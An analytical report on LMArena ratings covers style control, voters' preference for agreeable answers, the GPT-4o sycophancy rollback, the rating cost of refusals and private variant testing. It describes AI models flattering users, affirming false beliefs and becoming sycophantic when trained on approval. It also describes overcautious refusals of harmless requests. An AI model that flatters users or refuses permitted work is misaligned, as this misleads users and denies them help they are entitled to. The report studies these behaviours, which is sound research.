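Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality using a public set of Arena battles. LMArena collected the battles between 17 April and 25 July 2025, according to its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Liu predicted the winners of 98,000 battles from 11 simple text features, such as word count, bold text and the number of paragraphs, without using the content of the answers or the models' names. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, meaning that they scored a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

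To test whether style was merely a sign of a better model, Liu looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. In these battles, predicting the winner from the models' identities was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53, while predicting it from style features gave an AUC of 0.585. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when two models are evenly matched.

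The result supports only the weaker claim that style predicts the winner. Two models that are equally good on average can still give answers of very different quality to the same prompt, because only one answers the question that was asked. If the better answer tends to be more developed, style will predict the winner even when voters judge only the content. An AUC of 0.585 is also not far above chance, so "decides" is too strong whatever the cause.

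Liu's figures for word count are more informative. The coefficient fell from 0.58 in the full data to 0.14 in the close battles, a drop of 76%. Liu's regression had no term for the strength of each model, so the full-data coefficient could include some of the effect of model strength, because stronger models write more. That is a good reason to include model strengths in the fit, as style control does, but doing so removes only the average difference in quality between models and leaves differences from one answer to the next.

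### Removing too much

LMSYS gives an example of how style control could remove real quality. Explaining its reasoning step by step makes a model's answer longer and may also make it better. The regression includes length but has no measure of reasoning, so it could attribute the improvement to length.

Suppose model A works through maths problems in full and model B gives only a final answer. A makes fewer mistakes and wins 70% of their battles, which puts it 147 points ahead. Voters in this example care only about correctness. But longer answers have also tended to be better across the rest of the site, so the fit has a length coefficient of 0.249. If A's answers are two units longer than B's, the fit attributes 87 points of A's lead to length and leaves it only 60 points ahead. A study using the style-controlled rating would then understate how much more capable A is.

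In tests with the Phare benchmark, models gave less accurate answers when told to be brief.

A randomised experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could randomly show voters either a plain or a formatted version of the same answer, with identical wording, so that any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Length is harder to test this way, because it is difficult to make an answer much longer without adding content that voters may reasonably value. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, but the work on sentiment eight months later was again observational.

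### Removing too little

Style control can't correct for a habit that none of its features measure. Suppose two models give equally good answers with the same length and formatting, but one begins every answer by complimenting the question. If it wins 55% of their battles as a result, it leads by 35 points. The models don't differ on any of the four style features, so the entire lead stays in the style-controlled rating and looks like ability.

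Sentiment control would remove some of the 35-point gain if Gemini labelled the complimentary answers very positive and the others neutral. Based on the 2025 coefficients, it would remove about 9 points, or perhaps twice that if the units understate the effect. The rest would remain because the fit corrects every model by the average effect of a tone, and these compliments raise the rating by more than that average.

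Arena's published method also doesn't count paragraphs, although Liu found that paragraph structure was one of the best predictors of the winner in close battles. Controlling for length may remove some of this effect, because answers with more paragraphs tend to be longer, but the rest would remain in the ratings.

Arena fits one coefficient for each style feature it measures, across all users and all kinds of prompts. But someone who asks for an essay plan probably wants more text than someone who asks for the capital of Peru. The average coefficient will therefore remove too little of the advantage of a model that writes at length only when users want it to. It may also wrongly lower the rating of a model that pads factual answers users would rather have in one line, by correcting for an advantage that the extra length never gave it.

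Style control could remove points that a model deserves for explaining its reasoning and leave points that it gained by flattering users, so the model's ability may not lie between its plain and style-controlled ratings. A safety trend that appears with only one set of ratings depends on how the study treats style, and a trend that appears with both could still come from something that neither set corrects for.

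## Whether flattering answers win votes

If voters like flattery, a model could gain rating points by flattering them, and none of Arena's controls would remove those points. But "flattery" can refer to several different habits, and there is much better evidence that some of them win votes than others.

### Tone, praise and agreement

Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure antibiotics will clear up my flu. Help me ask my doctor for some." The model could reply with warmth and sympathy, praise the user for acting early, or agree with the user's false belief by drafting the request without mentioning that antibiotics don't work against flu. A model can do any of these without the others. For example, it can be warm and still correct the mistake.

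Arena's sentiment features measure praise, but not whether the chatbot accepted a false claim. Effusive praise will often push an answer's label towards "very positive", but so can ordinary friendliness. The small effect of tone in Arena's regression is therefore no evidence about how many votes agreement wins.

Some sycophancy tests mix the three as well. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test for personal advice that counts, among other things, how often answers comfort the user, hedge their advice or accept the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth towards sycophancy. A model could score badly for being kind even when its advice is sound.

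### What people choose in experiments

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expect of AI. It is less clear whether they favor truthful answers when choosing between actual ones.

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of answers to a user with a misconception. One answer agreed with the misconception and the other was truthful and helpful. Five workers judged each pair. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The researchers also tested Claude 2's preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and can be used to score answers during training. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

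The crowd workers judged answers to someone else's misconception, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make the workers' feedback more reliable. An Arena voter judges answers to their own prompt and may well hold the mistaken belief, so these results probably understate how often a voter would choose the agreeable answer.

Later experiments put participants in the user's place. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two, and the version in *Science* (2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants. In two of the three, participants imagined themselves in a conflict based on a Reddit post whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the other experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with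 either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. But the sycophantic replies left them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

One of these experiments, with 804 participants, varied tone (warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like) separately from endorsement. Endorsement raised the quality rating by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, while tone had no significant effect of its own. This suggests that controlling for tone would miss most of what these participants liked.

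The experiments differ from an Arena battle in two ways. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, and so could not compare endorsement with criticism. The replies were also extreme, because participants were told either that they were right or that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination. Instructions to be more sycophantic increased this gap to 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable,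 and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

The two sets of results are compatible. People may dislike a chatbot that tells them they behaved badly, but also find a chatbot unhelpful if it only takes their side. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, a model that flattered much more than its rivals would lose votes.

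*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the experiment most like an Arena battle. In it, 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. An Arena voter who wants working code or a correct date has less reason to care about feeling understood.

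### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which it trained a model partly on users' approval and the model began to flatter them. On 24 April 2025 the company started rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it withdrew a few days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

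OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

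OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before launch, generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to launch it based on the positive numbers.

Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

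The episode shows that optimising for quick approval can make a model more sycophantic, and that a small trial with users can miss the problem. Such trials at OpenAI include side-by-side comparisons, much like Arena battles, but OpenAI didn't publish separate results for these comparisons, and users may have liked the update for its other changes. We also can't tell from the episode how Arena's voters would have rated the withdrawn version. GPT-4o's rise to second place on Arena came after a different update, in March.

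Training on preferences doesn't always make models more sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of their training. The stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the earlier stage, in which models learn from example answers.

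### Sycophancy in Arena votes

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in Arena's own votes. They sampled up to 50,000 battles and kept the 12,759 in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

The grader also flagged two kinds of mistake. Inappropriate agreement means failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback means strongly challenging a valid one. The table compares the answer that won the vote with the one that lost:

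| | Winner higher | No difference | Winner lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Inappropriate agreement | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% |
| Inappropriate pushback | 2.2% | 91.5% | 6.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. When only one of them agreed inappropriately, it won 55% of the time. But when only one pushed back inappropriately, it lost 74% of the time. Some of the advantage of agreeable answers is therefore deserved, because arguing with a user who is right is an error.

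Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The Arena figures support the claim that it is weak better than the claim about where it is concentrated. For valid factual claims, the winning answer was the more agreeable one 14.2 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points, the largest they list for Arena. Flattery could do real harm in these conversations, though only 18% of the battles with a claim touched on morals or relationships.

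The gap also varied with what the user wanted. When users made valid claims, it was 21.8 points if they seemed defensive or keen for validation and 13.4 if they invited criticism. When users invited criticism and were wrong, the gap reversed to −3.5 points, so at least some voters choose the answer that corrects them.

Like Arena's raw figures for tone, these raw win rates may partly reflect differences in the models' strength. Adding the difference in agreeableness to Arena's regression, alongside length and formatting, would give a better estimate.

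The grader's errors, by contrast, probably make voters' preference for agreeable answers look smaller than it is, because random labelling errors shrink a measured preference. Two other AI graders also found this preference, with gaps of 9.2 and 10.2 points against the original 8.6. But in a check that included a second dataset, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether they tied, only 54% to 61% of the time.

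A smaller analysis in the ELEPHANT paper covered 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, including 359 from LMSYS. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. This suggests a preference for gentle wording more than for agreement, although the result combines all three datasets.

### How many points flattery might be worth

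Many prompts, such as requests for a regular expression or a translation, contain no opinion to agree with, so they give the model little chance to be sycophantic except by adding a compliment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a claim in at least a quarter of the battles they sampled, and many of those claims were valid.

Suppose two models are equally good, but one gives the more agreeable answer whenever the user makes a claim. If users make claims in a quarter of battles and the agreeable model wins 59% of those, it wins about 52% overall, which gives it a 16-point rating lead. That is more than half the gap between first and tenth place in late November, but only 7% of the gap between the leader and the small Granite model. Flattery on this scale could change the order of neighbouring models, but it would not explain most of a trend across models hundreds of points apart.

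The estimate of sixteen points is probably too high for most pairs of models. Sycophancy can raise a model's rating only to the extent that the model is more sycophantic than its rivals, and in half of the battles where the prompt contained a claim, the two answers were equally agreeable. But the estimate could be too low if grading errors hid much of the preference for agreeable answers, and it leaves out praise in response to prompts that contain no claim.

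Seeing a rival answer should also limit the effect of flattery. In the antibiotics example, a user who sees only the agreeable draft may never learn about the mistake. In a battle, the other answer may explain that antibiotics don't work against viruses, and the user can look it up before voting. But a correction may also seem ruder next to an answer that simply helps. The 59% already includes both effects, since every voter in the sample saw two answers.

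A model also doesn't need to agree with false claims to rank highly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts they wrote to invite undue agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed inappropriately in about 0.2% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 48%. Claude Opus 4.6 still ranked seventh on Arena in late November. One model's rank can't rule out an effect of sycophancy on ratings, but it shows that other qualities can make up for any votes a model loses by correcting people.

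### Which sycophancy tests resemble Arena

How closely a sycophancy score is tied to Arena's votes depends on the test, and the tests often disagree. The three that Yang and colleagues used are very different. SycEval asks maths and medical questions, argues against the model's answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and counts how often the model abandons a correct answer. A test by Perez and colleagues describes a user's background and beliefs, then counts how often the model picks the user's side of an argument. The third is ELEPHANT. Each cell gives the score in percent before the model learned from example answers, after it did so, and at the end of training:

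| Model | SycEval | Perez | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

Learning from examples made all three models less sycophantic on SycEval but more sycophantic on the other two tests, so whether training appears to increase sycophancy depends on the test. Results for finished models also differ between tests. In the ELEPHANT paper, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of eight models and GPT-4o was among the most sycophantic, whereas SycEval had found the reverse.

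Results can vary even within a single kind of test. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, with and without a user's suggested answer. Larger models were better at sticking to a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, but no better at recovering from their own errors when the user suggested another wrong answer. The wording of the suggestion also affected average accuracy, which fell by 29 percentage points when the user presented a wrong answer as something "we" think.

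Sycophancy also varies with the type of request. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models on 350 prompts of seven types, using another AI model to score sycophancy from 1 to 5. Without special instructions, demands for praise led to an average score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for requests to help with something unethical. Whether the model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores, so a refusal rate is a poor substitute for a sycophancy measure. The scores are less certain because the scoring model was also a Gemini model and the five people who checked its work were mostly Keough and family members.

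Among the Arena battles with a claim, 86% included a factual claim and 64% included a claim about the user's own actions or work. Tests in which someone asks for help with a plan or an essay they present are therefore close to what many Arena users do. ELEPHANT's open-ended advice questions are also realistic, but they cover a smaller part of Arena's traffic. A short biography followed by two options and a series of scripted rebuttals are both unlike most prompts on the site, although Arena users can push back before voting.

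The prompts that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote look like ordinary messages, but none contains a valid claim, so agreeing is nearly always risky. Agreeing is often correct on Arena, so a model that challenges everything would do well on their test but lose Arena votes.

Sycophancy in chatbots that remember their users may also differ from what Arena voters see. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the prompt, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. An ordinary Arena battle gives the models no such profile, so a model gains no votes there from becoming much more sycophantic when it has one.

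## What refusing a request does to a rating

A model loses far more votes by declining a request than by disagreeing with the user. The more agreeable of two Arena answers won 59% of the time, but a model that declined for ethical reasons while the other model simply answered won only 4% of the time. The 4% figure comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), the most detailed study of refusals in Arena's votes. How much refusals lower a model's rating depends mainly on how often users send prompts that it declines.

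### How voters treat a refusal

Pasch used the public set of 57,477 Arena battles, which dates from when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking. He kept only the 49,938 battles with a single prompt, so his data leaves out chats where the user argues with a refusal or tries to get around it.

The study separates ethical refusals from technical ones. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request seems unsafe, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or ability, as when a user asks for today's gold price. Pasch also counted disclaimers, in which the model raises a concern but still attempts the task.

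He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to label the rest. RoBERTa correctly labelled 88% of the answers he had set aside for testing. Those answers came from battles containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", so refusals were much more common among them than on Arena as a whole. If RoBERTa mistook 1% of ordinary answers for refusals, these mistakes would make up about one in seven of the refusals it found, and voters would look more tolerant of refusals than they are.

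The last column of the table counts a tie as half a win, as Arena's fit does:

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 45.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |

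Ties are common for refusals, probably because two models often refuse the same prompt. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options on the site: "A is better", "B is better", "tie", and "both are bad". Voters could choose "both are bad" when both models refused. Pasch reports a single figure for ties, which presumably includes both "tie" and "both are bad" votes.

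The averages include battles between two refusals, so they understate how much refusing lowers a model's score when the other model answers. Pasch therefore ran a regression that accounts for which model wrote the answer, what kind of answer the other model gave, and the length of both answers. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. If a tie counts as half a win, an ethical refusal lowered a model's score by about 35 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by about 19.

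Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, objects that Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment. The omission matters less here than in most observational studies, because both answers in a battle respond to the same prompt, so an unreasonable prompt can't by itself explain why one answer beat the other.

Kireyev's own study used ordinary chats and compared near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. It produced 13 precise estimates, some for the same model in different datasets. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The penalty for refusing is more consistent on Arena, perhaps because an Arena voter already has another answer on the screen, while someone using a single chatbot may rephrase the request.

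### Which refusals lose fewer votes

Pasch used OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity, to check the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. It flagged only 30% of them. Many of the others were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game.

Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of their battles and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged prompts. Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. Part of the difference could instead come from how the other model responded, which these figures don't account for. If both models refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, neither loses to an actual answer. Refusals of prompts flagged for illegal activity ended in ties 51% of the time, which suggests that both models often refused.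 Refusals of prompts flagged for violence didn't fit the overall pattern, winning only 5% of their battles.

Ethical refusals were more likely to win when they were longer, by 9 percentage points per standard deviation of length. Pasch appears to have measured that standard deviation across all answers, and most refusals are short, so a typical refusal would need to become several times longer to gain 9 points. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Length had no clear effect on how often technical refusals won.

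Longer refusals may do better because they contain something useful. Pasch counted an answer as a refusal even if it gave reasons or offered a legal alternative, so voters may have been rewarding the alternative. Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations help on their own. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding explanations to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with those refusals from 1.23 to 1.91.

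The same experiment found that people were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, which are made-up false answers. If Arena's voters react similarly, a response that gives no gold price because the model lacks live data could lose to one with an invented price. Some technical refusals show a real lack of ability, and a capability rating should count those against the model. But the votes don't separate them from cases where "I don't know" was the right answer.

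Raising a concern and then answering hurts a rating much less than refusing does. Responses with ethical disclaimers did about as well overall as ordinary answers, partly because some of the responses they were compared with were outright refusals. Against ordinary answers, they won 27% of the time, while ethical refusals won 4%.

### The same refusals before AI judges

Many benchmarks replace human voters with a language model that picks the better answer. In a companion study, Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same battles to two such judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The scores again count a tie as half a win:

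| Judge | Ethical refusals: win | Tie | Score | Technical refusals: win | Tie | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 8% | 41% | 28.5% | 16% | 39% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 40.5% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 34.5% | 24% | 9% | 28.5% |

Pasch emphasises that ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when people voted. That comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because GPT-4o seldom declares a tie. For ordinary answers, it did so only 9% of the time, against 31% for people. If ties count as half a win, the gap in refusals' win rate shrinks from 23 percentage points to 12.

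In regressions that account for answer length and the rival's behaviour, human voters still penalised ethical refusals more than AI judges did. The penalty was about 30 percentage points with human voters, 20 with Llama and 9 with GPT-4o. The human figure is lower than the 35 in the main study because these regressions don't account for which model wrote the answer. For technical refusals the penalties were 18, 27 and 19, so the AI judges were more lenient than humans only towards ethical refusals. Pasch suspects that the judges' own safety training is responsible, but didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a model that makes ethical refusals would lose fewer points on a leaderboard that used GPT-4o as its judge than on Arena.

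### What refusals cost in rating points

Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses in 3% of their battles and the other answers. In those battles, the refusing model's win rate falls from 50% to 15%, matching the drop of 35 percentage points in Pasch's main regression. Its overall win rate falls by 0.03 × 35, or about one percentage point, to 48.95%. Under the rating formula, that puts it about 7 rating points below its rival.

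The cost grows roughly in proportion to the share of battles in which the model refuses and its rival doesn't:

| Share of battles | Fall in win rate | Cost in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.1 percentage points | 1 |
| 1% | 0.35 | 2 |
| 3% | 1.05 | 7 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 24 |
| 20% | 7 | 49 |

In late November 2026, losing 7 points would have moved the fifth-placed model below the tenth. As with flattery, an effect of this size barely matters when comparing models hundreds of points apart. Refusals would matter more in a study of similarly rated models if some refused a tenth of requests and others almost none.

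In Pasch's data, 2.7% of answers were ethical refusals, so 3% is a reasonable guess for a typical model's refusal rate there. The share may be lower today. According to Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, the proportions of coding, maths and other hard prompts had been rising since the site's launch, and such prompts seldom give a model an ethical reason to refuse. Newer models may also refuse different things.

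Refusing lowers a strong model's rating more when its rival is weak, because the model would probably have won those battles by answering. A model 200 points ahead of its rival wins 76% of their battles. If it refuses in 5% of them and scores 15% in those, its lead falls to about 172 points. The same refusals against an equal rival would put it only 12 points behind.

Refusals could narrow the rating gap between the leading commercial models and weaker open ones. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena's data to model how users choose between the two groups. They found that commercial models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete on risky prompts.

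Style control probably hides part of the penalty, because refusals tend to be short. A 20-token refusal against a 380-token answer has a length ratio of −0.9. If the standard deviation of the ratio is 0.3, that is three standard deviations, and LMSYS's 2024 length coefficient predicts a win rate of 32% for the shorter answer. The fit would then attribute about half of the drop from 50% to 15% to length, and the penalty in the 3% example would be about 4 points instead of 7. This is a rough estimate, because the actual standard deviation is unknown. LMSYS has also suggested adding words associated with refusal as a style feature, which would remove more of the penalty.

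### Arena's ranking without refusals

Arena has a leaderboard category called "Exclude Refusal", which drops every battle in which at least one model refused and fits the ratings to the rest. In this category, a model doesn't lose points for refusing or gain them just for answering when its opponent refused.

Arena finds refusals by matching keywords, using phrases such as "I can't assist". This will miss refusals in which the model politely changes the subject. It can also remove battles in which neither model refused, for example when a model apologises and then does the task. Pasch used a similar search only to pick battles to label by hand. About 35% of the answers in that sample were refusals and 25% were disclaimers. Arena's list of phrases may be stricter, but keyword matching alone clearly doesn't separate refusals from disclaimers reliably.

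Arena's post gives no ratings for the category. Arena has since published its leaderboard history with a column for the category, so researchers can check how far cautious models rise when refusals are left out. They should compare each model's change with other models' changes, because the whole scale can shift between categories. If a cautious model rises by 12 points and most models rise by 4, the remaining 8 points are a rough estimate of how much its refusals lower its rating.

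Some of those 8 points could also come from the prompts themselves. Dropping the battles removes many questions about drugs, hacking or violent fiction, and a model may be unusually good or bad at the ones it answers.

### Careful and overcautious models

A model loses votes when it refuses a request that the other model answers, whether or not the refusal is justified. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent may prevent harm, while refusing to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer is a mistake that helps no one.

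Pasch found that refusing a flagged prompt lowered the score by about 18 percentage points compared with an ordinary answer, and refusing an unflagged one lowered it by about 25. As a rough estimate from these figures, a model that refuses flagged prompts in 4% of its battles and nothing else would lose about 5 rating points. A model that answers every flagged prompt but refuses unflagged ones in 2.8% of its battles would lose about the same. The flags are an imperfect guide to harm, but because the two losses are so similar, nobody can tell from the rating which model is safer.

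Other evidence suggests that people pay more attention to being refused than to whether the request deserved to be refused. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

A low refusal rate is just as ambiguous. A model may rarely refuse because it recognises harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, or because it helps with almost anything. Only the first takes some ability, but both models avoid the penalty for refusing and would help produce a downward slope in a plot of refusal rates against Arena ratings.

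## Private testing, unequal sampling and the choice of which score to publish

Before releasing a model, a developer can enter several versions of it on Arena under code names, see how voters rate each one, and release the version that did best. Arena publishes a rating only for the released version. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this practice and unequal access to Arena's data have skewed the ranking in favour of a few large companies. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models Arena ranks. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in surprisingly few battles.

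### What selection adds to a rating

A rating from about 1,200 votes has a standard error of roughly 10 points, so identical models can come out 10 or 15 points apart. If a developer enters ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,400, and collects about 1,200 votes on each, the highest will be rated about 1,415 on average, because the expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer releases that variant, its rating will start out about 15 points too high.

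Each additional variant adds less to the inflation. With the same standard error, the best of 2 variants would look 6 points too high, the best of 27 about 20, and the best of 50 about 22. Votes cast after the release reduce the inflation because nobody used them to choose the model. If Arena keeps the 1,200 private votes and adds 3,600 new ones, the inflation falls from 15 points to about 4.

If the ten variants really differ, and their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top variant will measure about 34 points above the average one. About four-fifths of that lead, or 27 points, is real. Fresh votes won't remove the real part, because voters do prefer this variant. That part isn't statistical error, but the developer has still selected for appeal. The variants may share nearly all their training and differ mainly in the last stage, which shapes how a model talks, so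 the winner could be 27 points more popular than the average variant and no better at reasoning.

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, on the live site without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies got 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Publishing only the higher of two such scores would add about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the 32B versions is harder to explain by chance.

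### How many variants each company tested

Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so the researchers had to find the variants themselves. From January to March 2025 they ran a script that opened about 150 battles a day and asked the models who they were. Arena discards votes from chats in which a model reveals its identity, which kept the script from affecting the ratings. The script collected 5,864 battles on the main leaderboard:

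| Developer | Private variants identified | One model's highest share of a day's battles |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 17.9% |
| Google | 10 | 34.2% |
| Amazon | 7 | 16.4% |
| Cohere | 4 | 10.9% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34.0% |
| xAI | 1 | 22.0% |
| Reka | 1 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 16.2% |
| Allen AI | 0 | 3.4% |

Cohere's four variants were part of the researchers' own experiments. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, which brought its total to 43.

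These counts are rough. Fourteen more code-named models never gave an answer that identified their developer, and such answers can be wrong. For example, several experimental LMArena systems that passed prompts on to other models answered that they were ChatGPT. The three months also included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release, so Meta's count comes from an unusually busy period. The count for a company with nothing to launch that spring may understate how much it normally tests.

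### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, and an experimental version of one of its models, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on Arena. The public could download only a different version. After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement that Willison reproduced on his blog, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

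Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many kinds of custom variants and that the experimental model was one of these, optimised for chat.

The thirty-place gap between the two versions is too large to be luck. They had the same name and presumably much of the same training, so most of the gap probably came from tuning for conversation, including length and tone, whose effects Arena's style and sentiment controls partly remove. A safety study that tested the downloadable Maverick that week and plotted it at the published rating would have paired one version's results with the other's rating.

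### Unequal shares of battles and data

Arena shows new models and leading models to voters more often than others. On 28 February 2025, a preview of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers' script opened. The daily shares in the table are each company's highest, from samples of 100 to about 200 battles, so they are too high for the same reason that the best of ten ratings is. Companies with more models also had more chances at a high figure, but this kind of noise can't explain the difference between 3% and 34%.

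More battles mainly narrow a rating's margin of error. They don't by themselves raise the rating, because Arena weights the votes to account for unequal sampling.

Developers also get data from Arena. A company that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt that Arena sends to the model. If a third party hosts the model, its developer can ask Arena for only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimate from shares of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Private variants give a company more data. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

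One month's prompts give developers some help in predicting the next month's. In 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models, about a fifth of each month's prompts were exact or near copies of another from the same month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% including near-copies. This overlap is small, and Arena has limited repeats of very common prompts since July 2025. A developer can learn more from the general mix of topics and languages than from repeated prompts, and can match that mix in its own training data.

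### Training on Arena data

To estimate what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each had the same amount of training, but the share of examples that came from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

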